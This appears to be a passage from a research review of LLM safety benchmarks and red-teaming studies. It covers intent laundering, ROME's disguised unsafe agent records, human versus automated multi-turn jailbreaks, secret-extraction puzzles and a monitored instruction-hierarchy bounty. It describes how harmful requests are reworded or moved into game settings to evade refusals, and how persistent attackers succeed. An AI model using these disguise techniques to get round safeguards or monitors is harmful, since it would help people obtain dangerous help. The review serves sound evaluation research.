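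Selection can't explain a difference this large, since even Zhang and colleagues' randomly chosen candidates worked on held-out models about half the time. The attack methods and the definition of success probably matter more. In the Gemma study, counting every non-refusal as a success would have inflated the carry-over rate by 6 to 16 times. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that earlier work found to agree well with people, so their results are probably not inflated that much. Running both sets of attacks on the same Gemma models, with one judge, would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks.

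## ROME and intent laundering: machine rewriting that keeps the harm and hides it

SafeVidBench's annotators reworded each question to keep the harm but make it harder to see. Two later studies used language models to do the same. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, rewrote records of AI agents behaving unsafely. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, rewrote the prompts of three common safety datasets.

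### How ROME rewrites a record

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by clicking buttons or controlling devices. Zhang and Zhu's procedure, ROME, starts from 100 records of unsafe agent behaviour in an older benchmark, R-Judge. The tested model reads what the user asked and what the agent did, then labels the record safe or unsafe. Because the tested model acts as a judge, the results are also relevant to how well model judges detect disguised harm.

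In one record, a user going away for a week asks an agent to save energy by turning off devices at home. The agent turns off the front-door security camera along with the lights. In the rewritten record, the agent starts a "standard energy conservation protocol" and puts the camera into sleep mode. The house is still unwatched, but the wording no longer draws attention to that.

This is an example of implicit risk, where technical or neutral language hides a harmful act. ROME also produces records with ambiguous context, where incomplete information makes a risky act look justified, and records with shortcut pressure, where urgency or authority discourages careful thought.

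Zhang and Zhu wrote 36 examples by hand, 12 for each kind of disguise. A model then rewrote each source record for each kind, using three or four relevant examples. Another model compared the rewrites with the original and discarded any that weakened or removed the harm. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on whether each remaining rewrite was challenging, plausible and a good fit for its kind. The finished set has 300 records, three for each original.

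Three computer science graduate students with no connection to the paper assessed all 300 by the same criteria. Zhang and Zhu compared the students' majority votes with the panel's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, which is high. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of items on which two raters agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if two raters each accept 80% of records, they would agree on 68% by chance, so agreement on 95% would give a kappa of 0.84.

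This figure is hard to interpret, though. If the panel had accepted all 300 records, its kappa with any other rater would be 0, because its agreement would equal chance. Perhaps some of the 300 had failed the vote, or Zhang and Zhu compared ratings on the separate criteria. None of the three criteria covers whether the record is still unsafe, and only the automatic comparison with the original tested that directly.

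In one published example, the original record shows an agent looking up how to remove the restrictions on an iPhone. In the rewritten record, the user is a cybersecurity student, the instructor has set the task, and the phone is isolated and kept for testing. Zhang and Zhu label both records unsafe, but many people would call the rewritten request ordinary coursework. If a model labels it safe, the added context may have misled the model, or the safe label may be reasonable.

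By definition, rewriting for ambiguous context and shortcut pressure should change the user's request and leave the agent's actions alone. But the rewriting model changed both the user's and the agent's messages in at least 98 of the 100 records of each kind.

### Three harder sets, three patterns

Each of the four tests (the original records and the three rewritten sets) combines 100 unsafe records with the same 100 safe ones. Zhang and Zhu report F1, which combines precision and recall and which Dinan and colleagues also used for abuse classifiers. Here it equals 2*h*/(*h* + *f* + 100), where *h* is the number of unsafe records the model flags and *f* is the number of safe records it flags. GPT-4o flagged 28 implicit-risk records and 50 safe ones, so its score is 56/178, or 31.46%. Calling every record unsafe would score 66.67%, which is higher than the scores of four of the six models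 on the original records.

| Model | Original | Implicit risk | Ambiguous context | Shortcut pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.22 | 57.72 | 80.22 | 62.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.51 | 63.47 | 74.47 | 85.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.09 | 42.86 | 57.14 | 46.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.89 | 42.53 | 46.33 | 43.43 |
| GPT-4o | 49.10 | 31.46 | 44.56 | 47.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.78 | 27.03 | 47.62 | 63.83 |
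| Average | 59.93 | 44.18 | 58.39 | 58.46 |

(For Qwen3-235B on ambiguous context, Zhang and Zhu's main results give 57.14, the same as the smaller Qwen model. The 46.33 comes from their detailed results and fits the error rates they report there.)

The implicit-risk set lowered every model's score, by 16 points on average. The other two sets each lowered the average by only about 1.5 points, but those small averages combine large gains and losses. Under shortcut pressure, DeepSeek-V3 gained 18 points, Claude gained more than eight, and DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 17.

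Zhang and Zhu conclude that the three sets expose different weaknesses and shouldn't be combined into one difficulty score. For example, DeepSeek-V3 averages 46.16 over the three harder sets and 45.78 on the originals, so a benchmark that mixed all three would have shown almost no gap. SafeVidBench also mixes its disguises, so its averages could hide similar differences.

The gains under shortcut pressure may come from flagging suspicious wording rather than from better judgment. Zhang and Zhu did not rewrite the safe records, so none of them has the added urgency or appeals to authority. A model that flagged every record containing such language would do better on the shortcut set and no worse on the safe one. Vidgen and colleagues addressed this problem in hate-speech data by having annotators write harmless versions of hateful entries. Zhang and Zhu name safe but ambiguous records as a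 next step.

GPT-4o's drop on implicit risk is probably overstated. The model flagged 50 safe records in each of the three harder tests, and it should have flagged the same 50 in the original test. But if it judged all 100 original unsafe records, its original score of 49.10 fits 41 correct flags and only 26 false alarms. With 50 false alarms, that score would be 42.93, and the drop would be about 11 points instead of 18. For each of the other five models, the scores fit the same number of false alarms in every test. GPT-4o still did very poorly on implicit risk, flagging safe records more often than unsafe ones.

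GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also on the panel that voted on how challenging the candidates were. This could have put them at a disadvantage, as in model-in-the-loop collection. Any effect is probably small, because a candidate needed two votes and the panel rated the records without testing a target on them.

#### Newer models

Zhang and Zhu later ran four newer models on only the unsafe records. The table shows the percentage of these records that each model flagged, excluding responses without a readable verdict.

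| Model | Implicit risk | Ambiguous context | Shortcut pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71.00 | 85.00 | 87.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.00 | 88.78 | 97.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.84 | 94.85 | 100.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.53 | 81.63 | 96.91 |

All four did far better than GPT-4o, which flagged 28% of the implicit-risk records, but implicit risk was still the hardest kind for each of them to detect. Zhang and Zhu also give F1 scores for these runs, but the runs included no safe records, so every flag was correct and the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. A model that called everything unsafe would score 100%. Sonnet's lead over Opus, the larger model, could therefore be due to greater caution as much as better understanding.

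#### Does it matter which model rewrites?

Zhang and Zhu used three rewriting models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to make versions of the three harder sets, then ranked 15 or 16 tested models on each version. The rank correlations between versions ranged from 0.899 to 0.980 and were highest for implicit risk. Absolute difficulty did change with the rewriting model, but Zhang and Zhu report only the correlations.

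So the choice of rewriting model affects the size of the measured gap more than the ranking of the tested models. But the three versions share their source records and hand-written examples, which makes high correlations more likely. No version had a human rewriter. Asking the people who wrote the 36 examples to rewrite all 100 records would show whether human rewrites are harder for models or just different.

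Zhang and Zhu also tried to fix the failures without retraining. Their method, ARISE, shows the tested model three worked judgments of similar records, taken from a library of 2,000. On implicit risk, it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 31.46 to 67.88 and cut its false alarms from 50 to 9, so GPT-4o could recognize many of these harms when given examples. GPT-5.2 gained very little, flagging 84% of the implicit-risk records without ARISE and 85.57% with it.

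### The case against alarming words

ROME changes the wording because Zhang and Zhu think existing benchmarks state their risks too openly. Golchin and Wetter make the same complaint about datasets of harmful prompts, and try to measure the problem in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, and HarmBench. They argue that both overuse "triggering cues", words and phrases that sound alarming. Some cues, such as "steal", are alarming anywhere, while others, such as "without getting caught", become alarming as part of a harmful request.

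They first identified the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and three-word phrases in the two datasets combined, and such cues are prominent among them. They also measured duplication by turning each prompt into a numerical representation and comparing every pair. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts had no near-duplicate, compared with 84% of HarmBench's and nearly 94% of a sample of school mathematics problems the same size as AdvBench. A model that refuses one AdvBench prompt may therefore get credit for the same refusal many times.

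Golchin and Wetter also claim that real attackers rarely write so openly. The claim is plausible for skilled attackers, but its support is older literature on security and deception rather than a sample of real misuse. Some people who want harmful help presumably just ask for it, and plain prompts test that case.

Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data vendor that could benefit if developers decide that the free datasets are inadequate. In *The AI safety illusion*, a post on the company's website, Golchin (2026) says better benchmarks are needed before anyone can credibly claim improved safety. The company's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the design, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

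#### Removing the words

"Intent laundering" changes a prompt in two ways. It replaces alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones, and it moves the request from the real world into an invented setting such as a game. The question about taking a biscuit without a mother finding out might become "In a castle game, how could a squire bring a honey cake down from the high pantry while the steward is elsewhere?" The answer would work equally well for taking the biscuit.

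Golchin and Wetter first removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, leaving 207 prompts. They also added StrongREJECT, which they had not used in designing the method, without the prompts it shares with AdvBench. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the prompts, given eight pairs of original and hand-rewritten prompts as examples. The table gives the average attack success rate over ten models, with one rewritten version of each prompt.

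| Dataset | Prompts | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86 | 87.54 | 83.68 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55 | 79.10 | 68.55 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54 | 88.06 | 84.52 |

(Golchin's post, from February 2026, has somewhat higher starting rates of about 5% for AdvBench and 14% for HarmBench, and nearly the same rates after rewriting.)

These gaps are eight to ten times the average gap on SafeVidBench, partly because the baseline rates of unsafe answers differ so much. Models answered fewer than one in twenty of the original AdvBench prompts unsafely, but more than a third of SafeVidBench's base questions, which were less blunt.

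The rewriting also changed how the models ranked. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest on the original prompts, each with an attack success rate of 0.5%. After rewriting, they had the two highest rates, 89% and 83%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 8.5% to 70.5%, which tied for the lowest. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the original and rewritten scores is about −0.1, compared with 0.97 between SafeVidBench's splits. Most of the rewritten scores are close together, so much of their order could be chance, but the 18-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude is too large to be chance.

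Golchin and Wetter then gave GPT-5.1 its failed rewrites and had it try again. After a few more rounds, every model's attack success rate was between 90% and 100%. Those figures count several attempts per prompt, so the success rate after a single rewrite is the fairer one to compare with the rate for the original prompts.

#### Is it the words or the story?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming words rather than on harmful intent. Their experiment can't establish this, because every rewrite could change both the words and the setting. A model might respond differently to the same neutral wording if the request were about the real world, or answer an alarmingly worded request if it were about a game. Testing two more versions of each prompt, one with only the words changed and one with only the setting changed, would separate the effects.

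ROME provides some of the missing evidence that wording matters by itself. Its implicit-risk records replace explicit language with technical language but, like the camera example, can keep a real-world setting. Every model scored lower on these records. The drop was much smaller than in Golchin and Wetter's results, but labelling a record is a different task from refusing a request.

Harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to steal a base in baseball, would provide another test. If the words alone cause refusals, a model should refuse these prompts too. Golchin and Wetter didn't include any, so their results can't show whether the models react to the words alone or to the words together with a harmful goal.

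#### Did the harm survive?

A request about a game can produce an answer that is useful only in the game. To exclude such answers, Golchin and Wetter counted a rewritten prompt as successful only if GPT-5.1 judged the response both unsafe and practical in the real world. They gave GPT-5.1 a description of the original harm, so a response that no longer helped cause that harm should have scored as safer. An original prompt counted as successful if the response was merely unsafe. The rewritten prompts therefore had to meet a stricter standard, so the difference in standards can't have caused the rise.

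A bigger worry is that GPT-5.1 both produced the rewrites and judged the responses. If it misclassified a rewrite as keeping the original intent, it might repeat the mistake when judging the response. Golchin and Wetter compared its labels with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 responses. The labels matched the vote on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%.

They report percentages instead of kappa because one label was far more common than the other. Kappa is known to understate agreement in that case, but percentages can overstate it because they include agreement by chance. If two raters each called 88% of responses unsafe at random, they would agree on 79%. With that much chance agreement, 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.53.

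Two experts agreed with each other on safety in only 82% of cases on average, and on practicality in 77%. GPT-5.1 rated 98% to 99.6% of the unsafe first-round responses practical, averaged over the models on each dataset, so those rates are probably too high. Even if a quarter of the successes were false, the average on AdvBench would still be about 66%, compared with 3.86% on the originals. The exact size of this gap is uncertain, but judging errors are unlikely to explain most of it.

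### HARDEN: harder cases with the same answer

Checking that a rewrite kept its meaning is easier when the original has a known correct answer. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests, none of them about safety. FinQA has calculations based on company reports, PubMedQA has medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, and ContractNLI has questions about whether a contract supports a given statement. The researchers changed only the input, and the correct answer had to stay the same.

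HARDEN searches for a hard version of each case over four rounds. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 writes up to 11 variants, using strategies such as adding plausible neighbouring rows to a financial table. Model-based checks discard variants that no longer support the answer or that look unrealistic, and a program discards malformed ones. The target model answers each remaining variant ten times. The next round starts from the variant with the lowest score above zero. In one ContractNLI case, adding formal introductory clauses that didn't affect the answer cut a model's accuracy from 100% to 30%.

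The researchers compared this search with a single rewrite by the same model, under the same checks. For the largest target, Qwen3.5-397B, a single rewrite lowered accuracy on FinQA from 73.8% to 72.7%, while the search lowered it to 60.5%. On PubMedQA, a single rewrite raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.5%, while the search lowered it to 37.9%. Across the three tests and three target model sizes, the search lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points.

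A single rewrite had a huge effect in Golchin and Wetter's study but almost none in HARDEN. The single rewrites in HARDEN mostly paraphrased or lengthened the text and left the decisive facts easy to find, whereas Golchin and Wetter gave their rewriter a specific weakness to exploit. A capable writer may need either a known weakness or feedback from the target to produce an effective rewrite.

Some of HARDEN's effect may also be luck, because the reported accuracy appears to come from the same ten answers that the search used to choose a variant. Suppose a model answers a case correctly 80% of the time and the search tries 44 variants that are no harder than the original. The lowest of the 44 scores would be 50% or less about three times in four. The real distortion is smaller, because many cases have more stable answers and some variants fail the checks. Collecting new answers to the chosen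 variants would measure it.

#### Where the checks and people disagreed

Kumaran and colleagues asked people who work in finance or healthcare whether test cases looked realistic, taking the majority of three votes. For each of two tests, they compared these votes with HARDEN's realism check on 20 genuine and 40 machine-written cases.

| Called realistic by | Genuine cases (%) | Cases by GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Cases by GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) |
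| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check, on FinQA | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| People, on FinQA | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Check, on PubMedQA | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| People, on PubMedQA | 95 | 100 | 60 |

On FinQA, the check's verdicts matched the participants' in 51.7% of cases, which is no better than chance (kappa = −0.031). The check rejected all 20 GPT-3.5 cases, 19 of them because the financial table was missing or too crude. Participants accepted as many of these as of the genuine cases. Their votes are therefore a weak standard for FinQA, and the check may have been right more often. Kumaran and colleagues screened participants by occupation but did not test their expertise.

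On PubMedQA, the people and the check agreed on 85.0% of cases, but kappa was only 0.135 because both called most cases realistic and would often have agreed by chance. The people seem to have been better at spotting weak cases here, since they rejected eight of the 20 GPT-3.5 cases and the check rejected two.

The check on whether the answer still holds is closer to what a safety benchmark needs if it claims to preserve intent. Human reviewers accepted 39 of 40 rewritten cases, including 19 of the 20 that this check had rejected. Either the check was too strict or the reviewers missed subtle errors, even though the interface highlighted every change. People reviewing rewritten safety prompts could miss changes of intent in the same way.

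At least two of the researchers labelled a separate set of 25 FinQA pairs themselves. They agreed on 21, and the check matched their label on 18 of those. It accepted two pairs whose answers no longer held and rejected one whose answer was still correct. The check takes a majority vote of three calls to Claude Opus 4.8, but all three calls agreed in each of these errors, so the vote did not prevent them.

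## Human and automated attackers given the same goals

The best way to test whether people find failures that automated methods miss is to give both the same harmful goals and the same target. *HarmBench* supplies a common list of goals for such tests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 merge the usage policies of four AI companies into a summary, then used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful goals by hand, 400 in text and 110 with an image. The attacker has to turn each goal into prompts.

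If two attackers have the same goal, target and settings, they can differ only in the prompts they write. One such setting is the permitted length of the response, which Mazeika and colleagues fixed after finding that it could change a success rate by up to 30%. They ran 18 automated methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked on every target and no defence stopped every attack.

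### People against six automated attacks

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, added human attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* tests four defences, each applied to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on 240 of HarmBench's text goals. RR and Cygnet disrupt the model's internal states when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model against disturbances to those states, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through a response.

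An experienced red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to attempt each goal in an ordinary chat window. If the attempt succeeded only partly, or a reviewer rejected it, another person could start from scratch. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the same goals.

| Defence | People (%) | Best single automated attack (%) | Any automated attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
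| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The automated results for Cygnet come from its developers' own paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result.)

The paper's summary says that people exceeded a 70% success rate against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. In this table, this is true of LAT and Cygnet. People stayed well below 70% against RR, and DeRTa was already weak against automated attacks, one of which succeeded on 35% of the goals.

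The automated results also predicted poorly which defence would hold up better against people. At least one automated attack succeeded on 20 goals against RR and 24 against LAT, which is no real difference, but people did 24 points better against LAT. Cygnet looked stronger than RR under automated attack but was weaker against people.

Differences in judging can't explain the human lead. A human attack counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and then GPT-4o approved it, and GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that people had approved. An automated attack counted if GPT-4o and one human reviewer agreed that it had succeeded. The human success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

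The effort allowed to each side is harder to compare. Li and colleagues gave human attackers a time limit but no message limit, while the automated attacks ran for their default number of steps. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more. The researchers warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

A smaller test put 43 questions to a model trained to forget hazardous biology. Human red-teamers recovered the answers to 51.2% of them, and at least one automated attack succeeded on 25.6%. Here the red-teamers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total. They had no technical experience in biosecurity, so specialists might have done better.

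### One message or a conversation

The people in this study could reply to the target as often as they liked, but each automated attack had to succeed in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn. If the other 8% were spread evenly over the four defences, people succeeded in one turn on 4% to 7% of the goals, which is close to the success rate of the best automated attack on RR and LAT.

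The study doesn't give a fair estimate of what people can do in one message, because nobody asked them to try, and a person who is free to hold a conversation has little reason to compress it. The study also can't separate the effect of having a human attacker from the effect of having several turns. Separating them would take two more groups: people limited to one message and automated attackers allowed several. Li and colleagues suggest both as future work. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't public at the time.

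Later automated attackers do much better when they get several turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in one. That 51-point gain is within the range of the human lead over the combined automated attacks in the Scale AI study, from about 20 points on DeRTa to 65 on LAT.

*MultiBreak* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It compares one-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals and finds that success rises with the number of turns. In one category it rose by as much as 44.8% with six turns. This figure probably overstates the usual benefit, because it comes from one of the five categories with the lowest one-turn success rates, some of which may have been low by chance. A separate program wrote the one-turn prompts, so the two sets of attacks differ in more than length.

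Better search has also helped automated attackers. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports 82% on HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-70B, where an older method called PAIR reached 60%. In the Scale AI study, PAIR reached only 5.4% against the RR defence and 5.8% against LAT. Because PAIR's success rate varies so much by target, AutoRedTeamer's 82% against Llama can't be used to predict how it would compare with human attackers on RR and LAT.

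The number of turns may also matter less than it appears to. *M2S* (2025) converted whole jailbreak conversations into single prompts, which succeeded about as often as the conversations, and on many models more often. Perhaps a conversation mainly helps an attacker find something that works, because each reply shows what to change, and the result can then be sent in one message. If so, the six automated attacks were at a disadvantage more because they used feedback poorly than because they sent only one message, although some of them did revise their prompts after failures.

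*MT-JailBench* (2026) has a suitable design for settling this. It compares automated multi-turn attacks component by component while holding the number of turns, the retries and the judging rules fixed. Adding human attackers under the same limits would give the comparison that the Scale AI study lacked.

In September 2026, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* cited the Scale AI conversations as evidence that skilled people exploit a conversation in ways that single-turn automation doesn't reproduce. The evidence supports that claim about single-turn automation, but not the broader claim that people beat automation in general.

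### A platform where automation did better

The largest comparison of manual and automated attempts, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), has the opposite result. It uses data from Crucible, a free website of security puzzles that the researchers' employer, Dreadnode, built and runs. In a typical puzzle, a language model guards a secret string and the user has to extract it. The data cover 30 puzzles, 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025.

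The researchers counted each user's work on each puzzle as one case, and counted the case as a success if the user eventually solved the puzzle. Users who automated at least some of their attempts succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

| How the user worked | Cases | Solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6 |
| By hand and with automation | 187 | 63.1 |
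| With automation only | 160 | 76.9 |

The choice of puzzle doesn't explain the difference. Weighting the manual success rate on each puzzle by its number of automated cases gives about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. Automated cases also had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 puzzles. Most of the five exceptions had very few automated cases, one of them only about two.

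A more serious problem is that users chose their own *method*, manual or automated. Someone who writes a program to attack a model is probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. Many visitors were casual. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved anything.

The labels make this worse because Mulla and colleagues didn't ask users how they worked. They inferred it from users' behaviour, with rules, a trained classifier and two language models. One rule labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, and another labelled any session with ten or fewer as manual. The second rule counted a person who gave up after three tries as a manual failure, but it also counted quick solutions as manual successes, so its net effect on the manual success rate is unclear.

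Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Across the whole platform, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but 48.79% of cases ended in a solution, so persistence mattered a lot. Part of automation's advantage may be that it can keep trying after a person would get bored and stop. On one puzzle, where a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt. Half of the automated or partly automated cases on that puzzle succeeded, and none of the few purely manual ones did.

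According to Mulla and colleagues, automation did best on puzzles that required methodically exploring many variations or matching patterns, while manual work sometimes did better on those that needed a creative idea. Their figures support the first claim more clearly than the second. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but the researchers point out that people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in a minute. Some of the other timings conflict. The text gives a solving time of 167 minutes for manual attempts on the database puzzle, but the results table lists no manual solutions for it.

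In both this study and the Scale AI one, the side that did better also had more chances to succeed. In the Scale AI study, people could hold conversations while the automated attacks got one message. Crucible's automated users made dozens of times as many attempts per session as the manual ones. Neither study shows which side would do better if both had the same number of messages and attempts. Crucible's puzzles also suit automation better than harmful requests do, because a program can instantly check whether it has the secret string, whereas somebody has to judge whether a response is harmful.

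### When a model chooses the goals as well

Automated methods can also find new goals instead of rephrasing old ones. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo propose harmful topics and write ten prompts on each. They tested the prompts on a model, told GPT-4 Turbo how often that model had refused, and asked for harder topics. After ten rounds, they kept the topics on which models often failed to refuse.

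Ten models gave unsafe responses to 38% of AutoBencher's prompts, compared with 28% of plain HarmBench goals and 8% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test designed mainly to detect over-refusal. The often-quoted 20% improvement is the average of these two differences, 10 and 30 percentage points. HarmBench is the more demanding comparison, and adding an automated attack to its goals raised the rate to 45%, higher than AutoBencher's.

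Much of the 10-point rise over HarmBench seems to come from model-in-the-loop collection. Five of the ten evaluated models had also served as targets during the search, and their failure rates averaged 18 points higher on AutoBencher's prompts than on HarmBench's. For the other five, the average difference was less than one point, and four of them, including both Llama models, refused more of AutoBencher's prompts than of HarmBench's. The exception was GPT-4o, which refused 82.9% on HarmBench and 49.8% on AutoBencher's set, perhaps because the search had targeted two other OpenAI models.

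#### Harder but milder

AutoBencher's safety prompts came from two searches. The researchers call the prompts found against Claude models, which were the strongest at refusing, the "hard" set, and those found against GPT and Mistral models the "easy" set. The Claude models were nearly perfect on the easy set, and most of the successful attacks on them came from the hard set.

Crowdworkers rated how harmful it would be to comply with each prompt, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extreme harm). The median was 2.5 for the hard set and 3 for the easy set. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues conclude that the stronger models' weaknesses probably involve subtler harms. Alternatively, the search may have found requests that a model has less reason to refuse. The raters considered 98.4% of the prompts harmful to some degree, but this included prompts that scored just above 1.

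A search that rewards only unsafe responses tends to drift towards borderline requests, because disagreement between a model and a judge is easiest to find there. AutoBencher limited this by removing topics that weren't harmful, but this yes-or-no filter didn't hold the amount of harm constant. Any benchmark with two splits could check for the same drift by having people rate both splits without knowing which is which. SafeVidBench's results include no such ratings.

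#### People writing on the same topics

AutoBencher includes one direct comparison of human and machine writers, though it concerns knowledge rather than safety. The researchers gave crowdworkers the topics that their search had found in three subjects and asked them to write challenging questions with the help of Wikipedia. The table shows the best model's error rate on each set of questions.

| Subject | Existing human-written tests (%) | Crowdworkers on the found topics (%) | GPT-4 Turbo on the found topics (%) |
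| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 5.6 | 13.0 | 32.1 |
| Science | 40.0 | 26.8 | 47.5 |
| History | 10.3 | 26.9 | 44.0 |

The machine's questions were harder than the crowdworkers' questions on the same topics in all three subjects. The crowdworkers' questions were still harder than existing tests in economics and history, so some of the difficulty came from the topics. But the comparison favours the machine, because the search chose those topics partly for how hard GPT-4 Turbo's questions about them were. Roughly 3% to 7% of the machine's questions also had wrong answers in the answer key, which would make correct responses look like model errors.

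*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for machine-written safety prompts. In its method, a model writes harmful prompts from the viewpoint of invented characters, without a starting list of requests. Eight large models gave unsafe responses to between 43.5% and 83.8% of the 820 prompts in its hard set. The rate never exceeded 8% on four datasets that the paper classes as human red-teaming.

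These rates are weak evidence about human writers, because the prompts differ in wording as well as authorship. When asked whether a prompt was harmful, the models recognised at least 76% of the prompts in every human dataset, and usually far more, but six of the eight models recognised less than 20% of the hard set. The human datasets contain mostly undisguised requests, much like a base split, whereas Diao and colleagues filtered their prompts with a program trained to predict which ones would succeed against six smaller models. A fairer comparison would use prompts that people had disguised and filtered in the same way.

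### Fixed attacks and people who keep trying

A challenge split contains attacks written in advance. An OpenAI project shows how much testing on such attacks can differ from facing a live attacker. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an order of authority in which instructions from the company that deploys a model outrank those from its users. In a typical task, the higher-ranking message tells the model to keep a PIN secret, and the attacker, writing as the user, tries to extract it. A short program checks whether the model broke the rule, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. The tasks involve conflicts between instructions rather than harmful requests, so the rates don't carry over directly to a safety benchmark.

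The researchers first tested the trained model on a fixed set of earlier human-written attacks, and it did significantly better than before training. They then paid 127 people to attack the models directly and repeatedly refine their attempts. Most combinations of model and task had a $510 bounty, split among everyone who succeeded. Winners therefore earned more when fewer people succeeded, and nobody gained by sharing a solution.

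| Target | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks where the attacker succeeded (%) | Success per attempt (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2 | 1.5 |
| After training | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1 | 0.2 |

The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that reads each response and blocks those that break the rules. It reduced successes from 31 to 19, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Training had reduced them from 98 to 31, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

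The last two columns show one reason a fixed split understates what a persistent person can do. A single attempt against the original GPT-5-Mini succeeded only about 1.5% of the time, so a test allowing one typical attempt per task would have made the model look more than 98% secure. People who averaged about 33 attempts beat it on more than a third of the tasks. A fixed split usually contains better prompts than a typical first attempt, since its authors worked on them, but it still gives the attacker only one chance per prompt.

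A live attacker also learns from the target's responses. A stored prompt that fails because the model recognises one suspicious phrase will fail on every run, whereas a person can read the refusal, guess the cause and remove the phrase. This matters most for a newly trained model, whose remaining weaknesses may be ones the prompt writers were not looking for.

The same project has another fixed set, made up of conversations people wrote while attacking earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5-Mini broke the rules in 14% to 17% of these, depending on which kinds of instruction conflicted. The live attackers' 36.2% is at least twice as high. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of persistence, though it is in the expected direction.

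Fixed tests can also understate the value of a defence. Against fixed attacks, adding protections such as the monitor to the trained model gave little extra security relative to the ability lost, and some protections reduced both security and ability. Guo and colleagues then trained an attacker model by rewarding it whenever it made the defended model break a rule. The attacker's success rate started low and rose during training, but it rose more slowly when the monitor was present.

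This automated attacker also shows that persistence isn't unique to humans, though people may still use it better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that people consistently outperform automated methods against frontier models, especially where a defence changes or depends on context. It describes a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people tried to hijack AI agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions before revising their text. The paper is a year old, and stronger attacker models may have reduced people's lead since then.

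A weakness of live testing is that no two models face the same test. The people attacking the trained GPT-5-Mini made about 60% more attempts per task than those attacking the original, which makes the trained model's lower failure rate more convincing. But such differences in effort would make two similar models hard to rank, because one might have drawn more determined attackers. A fixed split gives every model the same prompts, and anyone can easily rerun it on a new model. A model's safety rate on a fixed split is best read as an upper limit on how safe it would be against someone with the same goals and a few hours to pursue them.

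## Standard and harder refusal tests in developers' system cards

AI developers run fixed refusal tests before releasing a model and publish the scores in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's cards have used a two-level design like SafeVidBench's since at least December 2024, with a standard set of harmful requests and a harder one. OpenAI has since replaced the harder set, and its newest card includes no scores on the standard one.

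### The two sets in the o1 card

OpenAI (2024) tested GPT-4o and three models of its o1 series, which reason at length before they answer. The standard test set has harmful requests in 12 categories, such as threats, extremist propaganda and instructions for self-harm, and harmless requests on sensitive topics to test for over-refusal. All four models had a safety rate of 99% or more on the harmful requests. OpenAI created a second, "challenging" set to measure further progress. On this set, GPT-4o had a safety rate of 71.3%, while the o1 models scored between 92% and 93.4%.

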